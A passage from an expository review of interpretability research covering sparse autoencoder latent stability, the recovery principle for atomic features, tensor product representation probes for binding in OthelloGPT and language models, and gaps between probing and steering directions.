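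Gerasimov and colleagues also examined the unstable latents, those that don't recur across seeds. These fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions very little, even though the test removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower frequency. As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, though each seed divided it differently. The region's effective number of dimensions is around 60% of the whole space's, against 80% for the stable latents.

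If this also happens with the variants of "the", a catalogue could be reliable evidence that the network distinguishes many contexts for the word, even though the number of variants and the boundaries between them depend on the seed. One dictionary might have a single latent for "the" in legal language, while another might spread it over several latents with no obvious connection to law.

### The recovery principle

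Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries are more consistent than this suggests. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K vectors from a fixed list of M, with nonnegative strengths, and they call the listed features atoms. M is probably enormous, so any dictionary we can train has fewer latents than there are atoms.

According to the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, such a dictionary finds the atoms that are most common in its training data rather than filling up with blends. A larger dictionary finds the same atoms and adds rarer ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and a correction meaning "no sidewalk". Separate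 words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been at least as efficient.

In the formal version, pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The dictionary has to reconstruct the activations nearly as well as possible, and the number of latents that may be active at once has to equal K. It must also be possible to observe the atoms separately, so whenever one atom is present, any other must be absent in at least some fixed share of cases.

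The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) shrinks roughly as 1/m, and the number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only as the square root of m. Making the dictionary four times as large therefore only about doubles the guaranteed number. In their simulations, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered a much larger proportion of atoms than the theorem guarantees.

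The theorem is compatible with Till's argument that an autoencoder will use a latent for v + w rather than for a rare feature, because the two assume different constraints on sparsity. Till's argument applies when training penalizes active latents, since a single latent for v + w makes the code sparser. The recovery principle applies when the limit on active latents matches the number of atoms in each input. If K latents may be active and every input contains K atoms, the autoencoder can represent each atom separately and gains nothing by merging two of them.

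### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of 90 million texts, doubling the number of latents each time from 512 to 131,072.

If the principle holds, the latents of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the small ones, plus a longer tail of narrow latents. By contrast, when the same data was divided into more clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, all the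 clusters became smaller.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on several collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Any two collections shared at most 15% of those directions, and typically about 1%.

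These percentages are compatible with the lower ones from Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues started from small dictionaries, which contain the most common features, and searched for each feature in dictionaries up to 32 times as large, which contain many more possible matches. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries with each other, including their rare latents. In both studies, and in that of Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that recur tend to be frequent, although Paulo and Belrose also found many frequent latents without a counterpart.

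But the dispute is about the narrow latents. Even if 70% of the latents in a small dictionary persist, the tens of thousands that appear only in the largest dictionary could still be composites, copies or arbitrary divisions of a region. Most of Bricken and colleagues' "the" latents are in this last group.

### When a lost latent returns

A broad feature may disappear from a medium-sized dictionary, as the one for prepositions seems to have done. The recovery principle implies that it should return in a large enough dictionary, alongside its narrower versions. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within larger regions, and biological species. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 and 131,072 latents identified the features best at every level.

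The letter "a" is a clear example of a loss and a return. The table shows how often the Gemini dictionary's latent for "a" fired on inputs with each two-letter prefix.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents allowed to be active | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

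In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the missing cases belong to separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues call these molecules, which are learned vectors that are sums of several atoms. The "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 times the "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the "a" atom, and the "ap" latent is about 0.84 times the "ap" atom plus 0.34 times the "a" atom. If the atoms are orthogonal, the shared "a" atom contributes about 0.12 to the cosine between the two latents, well below the 0.5 that equal parts would give.

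As the dictionary grows, one latent first represents the whole family, then each latent represents the family together with one of its members, and finally the family and its members have separate latents. The decomposition is partly circular because Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, so those latents count as pure atoms even if a larger dictionary would split them. The firing rates in the table don't depend on this choice.

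The cause of the return is less certain, because the larger dictionaries also had a higher limit on active latents. The limit was 32 for dictionaries up to size 4,096, then 64, and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the "a" latent was no longer lost. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. That explanation fits the arithmetic of composites better than a shortage of dictionary entries does.

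Other findings make this conclusion harder to generalise. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose found that raising the number of active latents makes dictionaries from different seeds less alike. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that the limit on active latents can be too loose as well as too tight, so both results could be true at different distances from the right number, which nobody knows for a real network.

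The theorem for hierarchies allows a specific feature to be stronger than the general one it implies. In that case, the specific feature's latent can't fully absorb the general feature, because the general latent would have to be negative to correct the excess. In the toy example of Chanin and colleagues, both features always had strength 1, so the general latent could switch off. Whether an autoencoder recovers a general feature from a real network may depend on which case is closer to the network's behaviour.

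Peng and colleagues apply the same account to the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge. They propose that the vectors are close because each contains the same atom for the San Francisco area, and that the L1 penalty in those dictionaries was too high. In their own experiments, the median cosine similarity among the latents for prefixes that start with "a" fell from 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

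This explanation is hard to refute as long as K is unknown. If a cluster persists in a dictionary with 34 million latents, one can always say that too few of them were allowed to be active. A fair test would fix a range of limits on active latents in advance, train on the residual stream of a language model, and check whether variants such as the two preposition latents separate into their parts. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. Embedding models may be an easy case, since a single vector for a whole text is unlikely to encode that a particular "the" came after "take".

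### Would bound pairs count as atoms?

Peng and colleagues also prove that the atoms are unique under a condition they call K-richness. Every set of K atoms must occur together in some inputs, with strengths that vary enough that a few smaller subspaces can't contain all the resulting sums. The atoms must also differ enough for a sum to determine its parts. Under these conditions, no other dictionary with M latents, of which at most K are active at once, describes every activation exactly. No dictionary of any size does so with fewer than K active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents for some inputs.

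We can infer from the expansion of outer-product binding that it does not meet this condition. We treat each pair vector π(vᵢvⱼᵀ) as an atom. If x contains "duck" and "wet" and y contains "capybara" and "sleeping", the active atoms are the four pairs that combine a feature from x with a feature from y, so K is 4. K-richness would also require inputs whose only active pairs are, for example, "duck with capybara", "duck with sleeping", "wet with capybara" and "brown with heron". No such input exists, because x would contain both "duck" and "brown" and y would contain both "capybara" and "heron", so "brown with capybara" and "duck with heron" would be active too.

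Nearly all sets of pairs fail in this way. With 1,000 features and exactly two active on each side, there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ possible grids. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose four of the million possible pairs, so only about one set of four in 170 billion can occur.

The recovery principle also assumes that the strengths of the active atoms can take any combination of values between 0 and 1, and products violate this. If "duck" has a strength of 0.8, "wet" 0.4, "capybara" 0.5 and "sleeping" 0.25, then the pair strengths are 0.4 for "duck" and "capybara", 0.2 for "duck" and "sleeping", 0.2 for "wet" and "capybara", and 0.1 for "wet" and "sleeping". The first times the last equals the product of the middle two. This is true whatever the original strengths are, so any three of the pair strengths determine the fourth.

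A dictionary might still find the pairs, because the theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. The grid of "duck" and "wet" with "capybara" and "sleeping" has only "duck with capybara" in common with the grid of "duck" and "brown" with "capybara" and "swimming". A learner that had found the space spanned by each grid could isolate that pair where the two spaces meet. But the strengths would have to vary, and the learner would have to find those spaces first, which the theorems don't guarantee for products.

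Matrix binding comes closer to meeting the conditions. The copies v and Av can occur separately and with independent strengths. The only combinations that never occur are those that would put more features in one position than that position ever holds.

If a dictionary recovers a bound vector, such as one for "preposition in scientific text", that vector would reappear in larger dictionaries and with other seeds, just as a simple feature would, provided the combination is common enough. It would persist because the network has a vector for it. Persistence can therefore be evidence that a narrow latent isn't an accident of training, but it can't distinguish a bound pair from a simple feature.

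Whether a lost general latent returns in a larger dictionary could be more revealing. If the preposition latents are composites, a dictionary with enough latents and the right limit should eventually contain one latent for prepositions in general, as happened with the letter "a". But if the network stores prepositions only as products with their contexts, and those contexts have no component in common, there is no general vector to recover with a dictionary of any size.

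## Tests for binding structure inside trained networks

A catalogue of vectors does not show the parts that may have been combined to produce each one. To look for these parts, researchers have used tasks whose structure they know in advance, such as a board game or a sentence with fixed places for its words. They can check whether the vector for a combination, such as "an opponent's piece on D4", can be computed from one vector for the content (an opponent's piece) and another for the place (D4). If it can, the network has many vectors for one concept and a rule that connects them.

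### The Othello board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello games. It receives only lists of moves, such as D3 and E3, and predicts which moves are legal next. Yet linear probes on its activations can tell, with 99% accuracy, whether each of the board's 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. Lee and colleagues call these three states colours. The probes have one direction for each colour of each square, or 64 × 3 = 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space.

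"Opponent's piece" therefore has 64 directions, one for each square, and the list of 192 doesn't connect them. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has to build all 192 from one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each colour. This TPR probe uses a learned linear map M to turn an activation h into a small table B = M(h). It then scores the claim that square s has colour c as

r_sᵀ B f_c

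The score is linear in h, so it equals the inner product of h with a single direction determined by M, r_s and f_c. Thus 67 short vectors and one shared map replace 192 long vectors.

With 52 dimensions for the squares and 2 for the colours, the TPR probe was still 99% accurate. It has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the linear probes' 98,304. To test whether the 192 directions simply lie in a smaller space, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to rank 80, which takes about as many parameters as the TPR probe. Accuracy fell to 85%. The compressed probes needed rank 120, and about 50% more parameters than the TPR probe, to reach 99%.

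Both comparisons make the TPR probe look somewhat better than it is. Adding the same number to all three colour scores of a square doesn't change the prediction, so two directions per square are enough. A set of 128 directions, with 65,536 parameters, could therefore replace the 192, and the TPR probe has 86% as many parameters as this smaller set. In the low-rank comparison, Lee and colleagues compressed probes they had already trained, whereas they trained the TPR probe in its final form. A probe trained at rank 80 from the start might do better than 85%.

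The number of dimensions matters even more. If the square vectors have 64 dimensions, each square can have its own dimension, and M can store any two directions for it. Lee and colleagues show that the TPR probe is then just the linear probes written in another form. With 52 dimensions, the TPR probe can't match the linear probes exactly, but it may come close.

Suppose each square holds +1 or −1 independently of the others and the network gives each its own orthogonal direction, so the squares share no structure. If we squeeze the 64 directions as evenly as possible into 52 dimensions, reading a square returns 52/64 = 0.81 of its true value, plus interference from the other 63 squares with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The reading has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time, so high accuracy at 52 dimensions is weak evidence that the squares share structure.

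One of Lee and colleagues' control experiments supports the same conclusion. They gave every pair of a square and a colour its own random vector, and represented each real Othello board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The 64 random vectors for "opponent's piece" are unrelated to one another, yet a TPR probe trained on these sums also reached 99%.

The square vectors that the probe learned are more informative. The probe receives no information about which squares are adjacent, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board. Lee and colleagues grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by the number of rows and columns between them, and calculated how much of the variance in cosine similarity this grouping explains (R²). R² was 0.54 for OthelloGPT, 0.24 for the control with random vectors, and 0.03 for a second control in which the colours on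 the board were themselves random and independent. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the game, because the states of nearby squares are related, but OthelloGPT's activations add to it.

The value of 0.54 means little except in comparison with the controls, because multiplying the square vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting M to compensate changes the cosines but leaves every score the same.

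Lee and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they changed an occupied square, for example from the player's piece to the opponent's, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. But edits with the ordinary linear probes worked just as well, so the experiment can't show that the network assembles its directions from parts. Lee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours. They ask, however, whether some sparse autoencoder latents might be interactions of this kind.

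### Three words in three places

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for the same structure in sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef". Their 29,645 sentences combined five verbs with 77 occupations, which served as both subjects and objects. They tested three embedding models and three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). For the language models, they used the last layer's vector at the full stop, where earlier studies had found information about the preceding sentence.

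They treated the words as fillers and the places as roles, and fitted the formula

h ≈ W(f_linguist ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

Here ⊗ is the outer product flattened into a column, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The learned parameters are W, b, three role vectors and one vector for each word. On sentences outside the training set, the fit explained 90–94% of the variance for the embedding models and 64–74% for the language models.

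Zhang and McCoy then derived an autoencoder from each fit without training it. It has one latent for each word in each place (77 + 77 + 5 = 159), so "linguist" has one latent as a subject and another as an object. To compute the latent for "linguist as subject", the encoder approximately undoes W, unbinds the subject role and takes the inner product of the result with f_linguist. The decoder is the encoder's approximate inverse. These autoencoders explained 96% of the variance on average, compared with 97–99% for trained TopK autoencoders. A formula with a single vector for each noun can therefore yield an autoencoder with two latents for each noun, as expected of echo features.

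The figure of 96% is higher than one would expect from the fits. For OLMo-2, the formula explained 64% of the variance, but the autoencoder derived from it explained 98%. The formula has to predict the sentence's vector from three words, whereas the autoencoder receives that vector as its input and only has to reproduce it. The construction doesn't limit the number of active latents, so latents for absent words can also contribute to the reconstruction, and the 96% doesn't mean that three latents are enough for a three-word sentence.

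Zhang and McCoy also measured how well each latent detects a particular word in a particular role. Their quality score is the probability that the latent is more active on a sentence with, say, "linguist" as its subject than on one without, counting ties as half. The trained TopK autoencoders scored between 73% and 98%. Even the higher scores don't show whether training alone produces a separate latent for each role or just one per noun. A latent that fired on "linguist" in either role would score about 99.4%, because only one in 77 of the sentences with another subject has "linguist" as its object.

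To test whether the models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy used activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the activation from another prompt. Their prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". They patched between prompts with different subjects at every layer and token, once with real activations and once with activations computed by adding the difference predicted by the formula. In all three language models, the effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999 and differed by about 0.001 on average.

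### A fit that unrelated vectors would also pass

None of these results yet shows that the two vectors for "linguist" are related. Suppose instead that a model has learned an unrelated vector pᵢⱼ for every filler i in every role j. If the filler vectors are linearly independent and so are the role vectors, then their outer products are linearly independent as well. Some matrix W will then satisfy

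W(fᵢ ⊗ rⱼ) = pᵢⱼ

for every pair, whatever the vectors pᵢⱼ are. The formula looks as if it shares one vector for "linguist" between two roles, but W can store a separate answer for each.

Filler vectors can be linearly independent whenever they have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers. Zhang and McCoy had 82 words, and gave their filler vectors 128 dimensions for the embedding models, 256 for the language models, and 128 for the patching experiments. The role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. The fits, and the autoencoders and patches derived from them, could therefore have treated all 159 pairs as unrelated.

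The fits still measure how close a sentence's vector is to a sum of one part for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. Because the test sentences differ only in these three words, any variance that the best possible sum doesn't explain must come from particular combinations of words, such as "linguist" with "chef". This variance is at most 10% for the embedding models, but could be as much as 26–36% for the language models, or less if training the fit didn't find the best sum. It could reflect the kind of binding in which a word's vector depends on the word it is paired with.

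Leaving some noun-role pairs out of the data used for the fit can separate related vectors from unrelated ones. If "linguist" never appears as a subject in that data, there is nothing from which to estimate a separate vector for "linguist as subject", but if the roles share fillers, the missing vector can be estimated from "linguist" as an object and from other nouns as subjects.

Zhang and McCoy ran this test on the embedding models, though not on the language models. They withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. In sentences with at least one withheld noun-role pair, the fit explained 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% in other sentences. If the subject and the object each account for about half the variance, a fit that could not predict the vector for a withheld pair would explain only about half. The actual fit must therefore have predicted most of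 that vector.

However, a simpler possible explanation for this success is that a noun adds nearly the same vector to the sentence whether it is the subject or the object, with only a small part that depends on its role. The fit could then reuse the vector from one role in the other, as a plain sum would. R² mostly reflects the largest components, so it could stay high even if the fit got the role-dependent part wrong.

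A second version of the test used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store it in one vector and then copy or reverse it. Zhang and McCoy withheld six combinations of a number and a position, such as 2 in first place. When they gave the fitted vector to the part of the network that produces the output, the output was right 94% of the time on sequences with a withheld combination, although for one network the figure was only 82%. Elimination could explain much of this success. If the sequences were random, about 88% of those with a withheld combination had exactly one. In those sequences, the other five numbers have known places, which leaves only one place for the sixth.

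### Several unfamiliar positions at once

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) designed a test that a network would fail if elimination were correct. It extends a method that McCoy first applied to recurrent networks in 2019. The researcher chooses a set of roles, fits a tensor product representation (TPR) to the network's vectors, and then replaces those vectors with the fitted ones to see whether the output changes.

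McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, the roles that worked best gave each letter's distance from both ends. With these roles, the output was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Distance from the end alone worked nearly as well, but distance from the start alone worked badly. For networks that copied lists, distance from the start usually worked well and distance from the end badly.

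The same kinds of network didn't need positions when the task was to sort letters into alphabetical order, where input order is irrelevant, and a plain sum of letters fitted well. Whether a network makes a copy of each letter for each position therefore depends on its task, so a catalogue of one network's copies may be of little use for understanding another network with the same architecture.

These experiments also give evidence about how many copies of a concept there are. One scheme defined a letter's role by the letters on either side of it, as Rumelhart and McClelland did for past tenses. It fitted worse than distance from both ends, even though it offers 729 possible roles instead of 21. McCoy and colleagues found the same in seven language models that had read lists of three to five nouns. Using the previous noun as the role gave 301 roles and a poor fit. Using distance from both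 ends gave 12 roles, and the fit was nearly as good as the real vectors. A noun in such a list would then have at most 12 copies instead of hundreds. But the nouns were arbitrary and their neighbours didn't affect their meaning, so the result might not extend to an adjective and its noun.

To measure the fits in language models, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the list or sentence from the vector at its full stop, and then gave it fitted vectors instead. In one case, sentences with varied grammar at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it did better with fitted vectors than with real ones, reconstructing 96% compared with 71%. They take this to mean that the model follows the TPR structure only approximately and that the fit removes the deviations. Another possible reason is that the fit receives every word and its role as input, so it can restore words that the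 real vector has partly lost.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a fit can succeed by treating each pair as a separate unit, so they also withheld pairs. They then grouped their test examples by n, the number of withheld pairs in each. A network that stored every pair as an unrelated unit could do no better than place the words from familiar pairs and guess the order of the other n words. The guess would be right with probability 1/n!, which is 100% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2 and about 4% for n = 4.

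The fits beat this baseline by a wide margin at the full stop in all seven language models, both for lists of five nouns and for four-noun sentences of the form "the poet helped the spy, and the chef called the judge". They also beat it for larger n in every small network except the ordinary transformer trained to interleave. As a check, McCoy and colleagues built artificial networks in which they knew the pairs were unrelated. The fits failed on withheld pairs in these networks.

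This result also rules out the constant offsets that composite latents produce. Suppose the vector for "lion in first place" were v_lion + u₁, and the vector for "pepper in second place" were v_pepper + u₂. A list of five nouns would then add up to the sum of the noun vectors plus u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅, and this total is the same in any order. To preserve the order in a single vector, position has to change each noun's vector in a way that depends on the noun, as multiplication by a fixed matrix does. Success on withheld pairs means the change learned from some nouns carries over to others.

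These language models meet both requirements of the offset test, since one linear map per position predicts vectors for unseen nouns and a constant offset cannot. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to finding v and Av in a language model, but it does not identify the mechanism that produces them. McCoy and colleagues note that a linearly transformed TPR can imitate every major binding method, including circular convolution, so a good fit doesn't favour any one of them. They also did not train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, so it remains unknown whether the copies would receive separate latents.

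The separate transformer shows that the order is present at the full stop, but not that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors at every layer, for every input token that varied between examples. The tasks included arithmetic, logic, simple Python programs and grammatical changes such as making a sentence passive. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by an average of at most about 2.4 percentage points on any task.

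They then edited single fillers or roles. For example, they subtracted the predicted vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject, so that GPT-OSS treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended output 90% of the time on average. Editing the vector at a word's own token was nearly enough to replace that word, but moving a word to another role required editing later tokens too.

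The fits again beat the baseline on withheld pairs in every task except arithmetic, but this test reveals less about binding in this setting. At a full stop, one vector has to encode several nouns and their order, whereas in the full input each word has its own token, whose position already gives the order. A fit could therefore succeed on an unfamiliar pair without any binding, by putting an ordinary vector for "spy" at the right token.

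### Networks and tasks that need less binding

The results from the sorting networks suggest that training produces binding only where it helps with the task. Binding may help too little in the training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can usually match a caption that mentions a red cube and a blue sphere to the right picture even if it ignores which colour belongs to which shape.

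In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on synthetic images of simple objects. CLIP could match a single object with its colour and shape, but did much worse when it had to keep the attributes of two objects apart or recognise relations such as "cube behind sphere". The researchers also tested models that combine word vectors by explicit composition rules, and the best of these performed at chance on the tests that required binding.

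Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) offered a different diagnosis in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They found that linear probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object from either the image vectors or the caption vectors alone. The information is lost when CLIP compares the two by cosine similarity, and a linear transformation of the caption vectors recovers some of it. CLIP's failure on matching tests is therefore poor evidence that its vectors contain no binding. However, a successful probe is also weak evidence of a binding mechanism, because even random layers can make combinations of features readable.

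Networks can also have structured vectors without binding anything. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to multiply numbers and whose vectors for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and each corner of the pentagon corresponds to a remainder after division by 5. The step from one pentagon to the other is the same at every corner, so each digit's vector is the sum of a part for parity and a part for the remainder. A catalogue that listed the ten digits separately would hide this structure, but the structure is only a sum, so it passes the parallelogram test for composites.

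According to Lee and colleagues, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai et al., 2026) found that transformers can separately represent the hidden variables that generate their training data. A network that adds together a separate part for each variable needs only one vector per value, as in Thorpe's compositional code. A dictionary with an entry for every combination would then be listing sums of these vectors. A sum is enough here because each variable has one value at a time. Representing the duck and the capybara takes more than a sum because both fill the same kind of role at once.

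### Links through a shared identifier

A transformer has another way to keep two items of the same kind apart, because it stores them at different tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which, for instance, Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. They proposed that the model labels each pair with an identifier. The vector at each token is then roughly

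| Token | Content | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | v_Alice | + b₁ |
| France | v_France | + c₁ |
| Bob | v_Bob | + b₂ |
| Thailand | v_Thailand | + c₂ |

The vectors b₁ and c₁ are two forms of the same identifier, one for people and one for places. To answer a question about Alice, the model can find the identifier at her token and then the place with the matching identifier. Attention is suited to this because it compares vectors at different tokens.

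Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by swapping identifiers. They added b₂ − b₁ at Alice's token and b₁ − b₂ at Bob's, without changing the names. The models then tended to answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. The same differences worked for other names, which supports the claim that the identifier doesn't depend on the content.

This kind of binding doesn't need a separate copy of each concept for each identifier. With 1,000 names and ten identifiers, a dictionary learner could describe the name tokens with 1,010 vectors, whereas using a different matrix for each of ten positions would produce 10,000. The smaller dictionary would have a single entry for Alice and contain no sign that the network links her to France.

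An ordinary sparse autoencoder would also miss the link, because it processes one token's vector at a time and the link is a match between two tokens. A latent for b₁ might fire on the first person mentioned in any text, and a reader would probably label it a marker of order. Someone who examined Alice's token would find "Alice" and "first person", but nothing about France. If a limit on active latents led the autoencoder to merge the two parts, it would form a composite for "Alice, mentioned first". Such composites would pass the parallelogram test, since b₂ − b₁ is the same for every name.

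Identifiers work only while the items stay at separate tokens. If the vectors were simply added at the full stop, the result would contain v_Alice + v_Bob + b₁ + b₂, and nobody could tell which identifier belonged to which name. A model might therefore use identifiers at the words and another form of binding at the full stop, where McCoy and colleagues found that one vector preserves the order of several nouns.

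Later work found that identifiers are one of several mechanisms models use. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists of linked items and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle. The models compensated by also using two other mechanisms. One uses the content of the linked item, so that after reading that Ann loves pie, a model can find "Ann" through "pie". The other uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

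In 2026, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS a Python task that also depends on links of this kind, between variable names and lists of letters. They edited the activations to move a letter from one variable's list to the other's, and GPT-OSS gave the output for the altered program 95% of the time. They edited every token that should change according to their formula, so the result is compatible with both an identifier shared between tokens and a separate copy of each letter for each variable.

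## Effects on prediction, steering and the human reader

McCoy and colleagues could edit every vector involved in a swap because their formula predicted which ones should change. A researcher who has only a feature catalogue may find one of a concept's vectors and miss the others. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that the best vector for detecting a behaviour could then differ from the best vector for changing it, which they call a predict/control discrepancy.

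### The toxicity example

One example is a layer that copies information from the previous token, so that t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If v_tox is the vector for toxic content, a toxic word's stream contains v_tox and the next word's stream contains the echo feature Av_tox. A linear probe trained on many tokens may learn v_tox + Av_tox. But researchers often train a probe on only the last token of a prompt to predict what the model will write next. If that token is a harmless word such as "and" after an insult, the probe learns Av_tox because it is the only sign of toxicity there.

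Someone who wants less toxic text might then subtract Av_tox from every token. How well this works depends on how later layers use the two copies. Suppose, for illustration, that the toxicity of the next word is 0.9 times the strength of v_tox plus 0.1 times the strength of Av_tox. Subtracting one unit of Av_tox, the copy that the probe detected, lowers the toxicity by only 0.1. The table compares four vectors of length one, assuming that v_tox and Av_tox are orthogonal.

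| Vector subtracted | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Av_tox | 0.10 |
| (v_tox + Av_tox)/√2 | 0.71 |
| v_tox | 0.90 |
| (0.9v_tox + 0.1Av_tox)/0.906 | 0.91 |

The last vector has the largest effect possible for its length. Its cosine with Av_tox is 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees, so a probe can be perfectly accurate and still be almost at right angles to the best steering direction. A dictionary that listed both copies would not contain the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so a researcher would still have to find them by experiment.

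The arithmetic doesn't depend on Av_tox being a copy. If insults often come with exclamation marks, a probe could learn the vector for exclamation marks instead, and subtracting that vector might have just as little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that probes easily pick up correlations with no causal role. Multiplicity is another reason to expect such correlations for every concept, because an attention head that copies the previous token copies whatever that token represents.

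### Discrepancies without copies

Wattenberg and Viégas cite Zou and colleagues (2023), Marks and Tegmark (2023), Li and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2024) as examples of the discrepancy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that two of these studies, by Marks and Tegmark and by Li and colleagues, found that a trained probe can steer less well than the mean difference. The mean difference is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

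A probe and a steering vector can differ even when the network has a single vector for the concept. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals the concept's strength plus unrelated noise, and another coordinate contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the concept's strength exactly, so the best probe is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the steering vector, computed as a mean difference, is (1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71.

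Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes. Up to a scale factor, each direction is

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as (1, −1) does in the example. When λ is very large, it is just the mean difference. They used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. A stronger push changes more of the model's behaviour, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral text equally.

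In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

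The gap was less clear for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two seemed to steer 27–56% better than the mean difference, but when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

In all six cases, steering worked best where a simple rule predicted it would. The rule is that only the part of the push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. This result fits the explanation with a single vector and a disturbance, but it doesn't rule out copies, because Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from the last token of each text. A copy that is absent from that token, as v_tox is absent at "and", would not show up in the mean difference.

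Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a larger gap between detection and control in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They asked it questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards. A direction built from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words also separated them almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the direction that made the model refuse to answer was only 0.12. The mean-difference direction detected invented entities perfectly, yet adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers.

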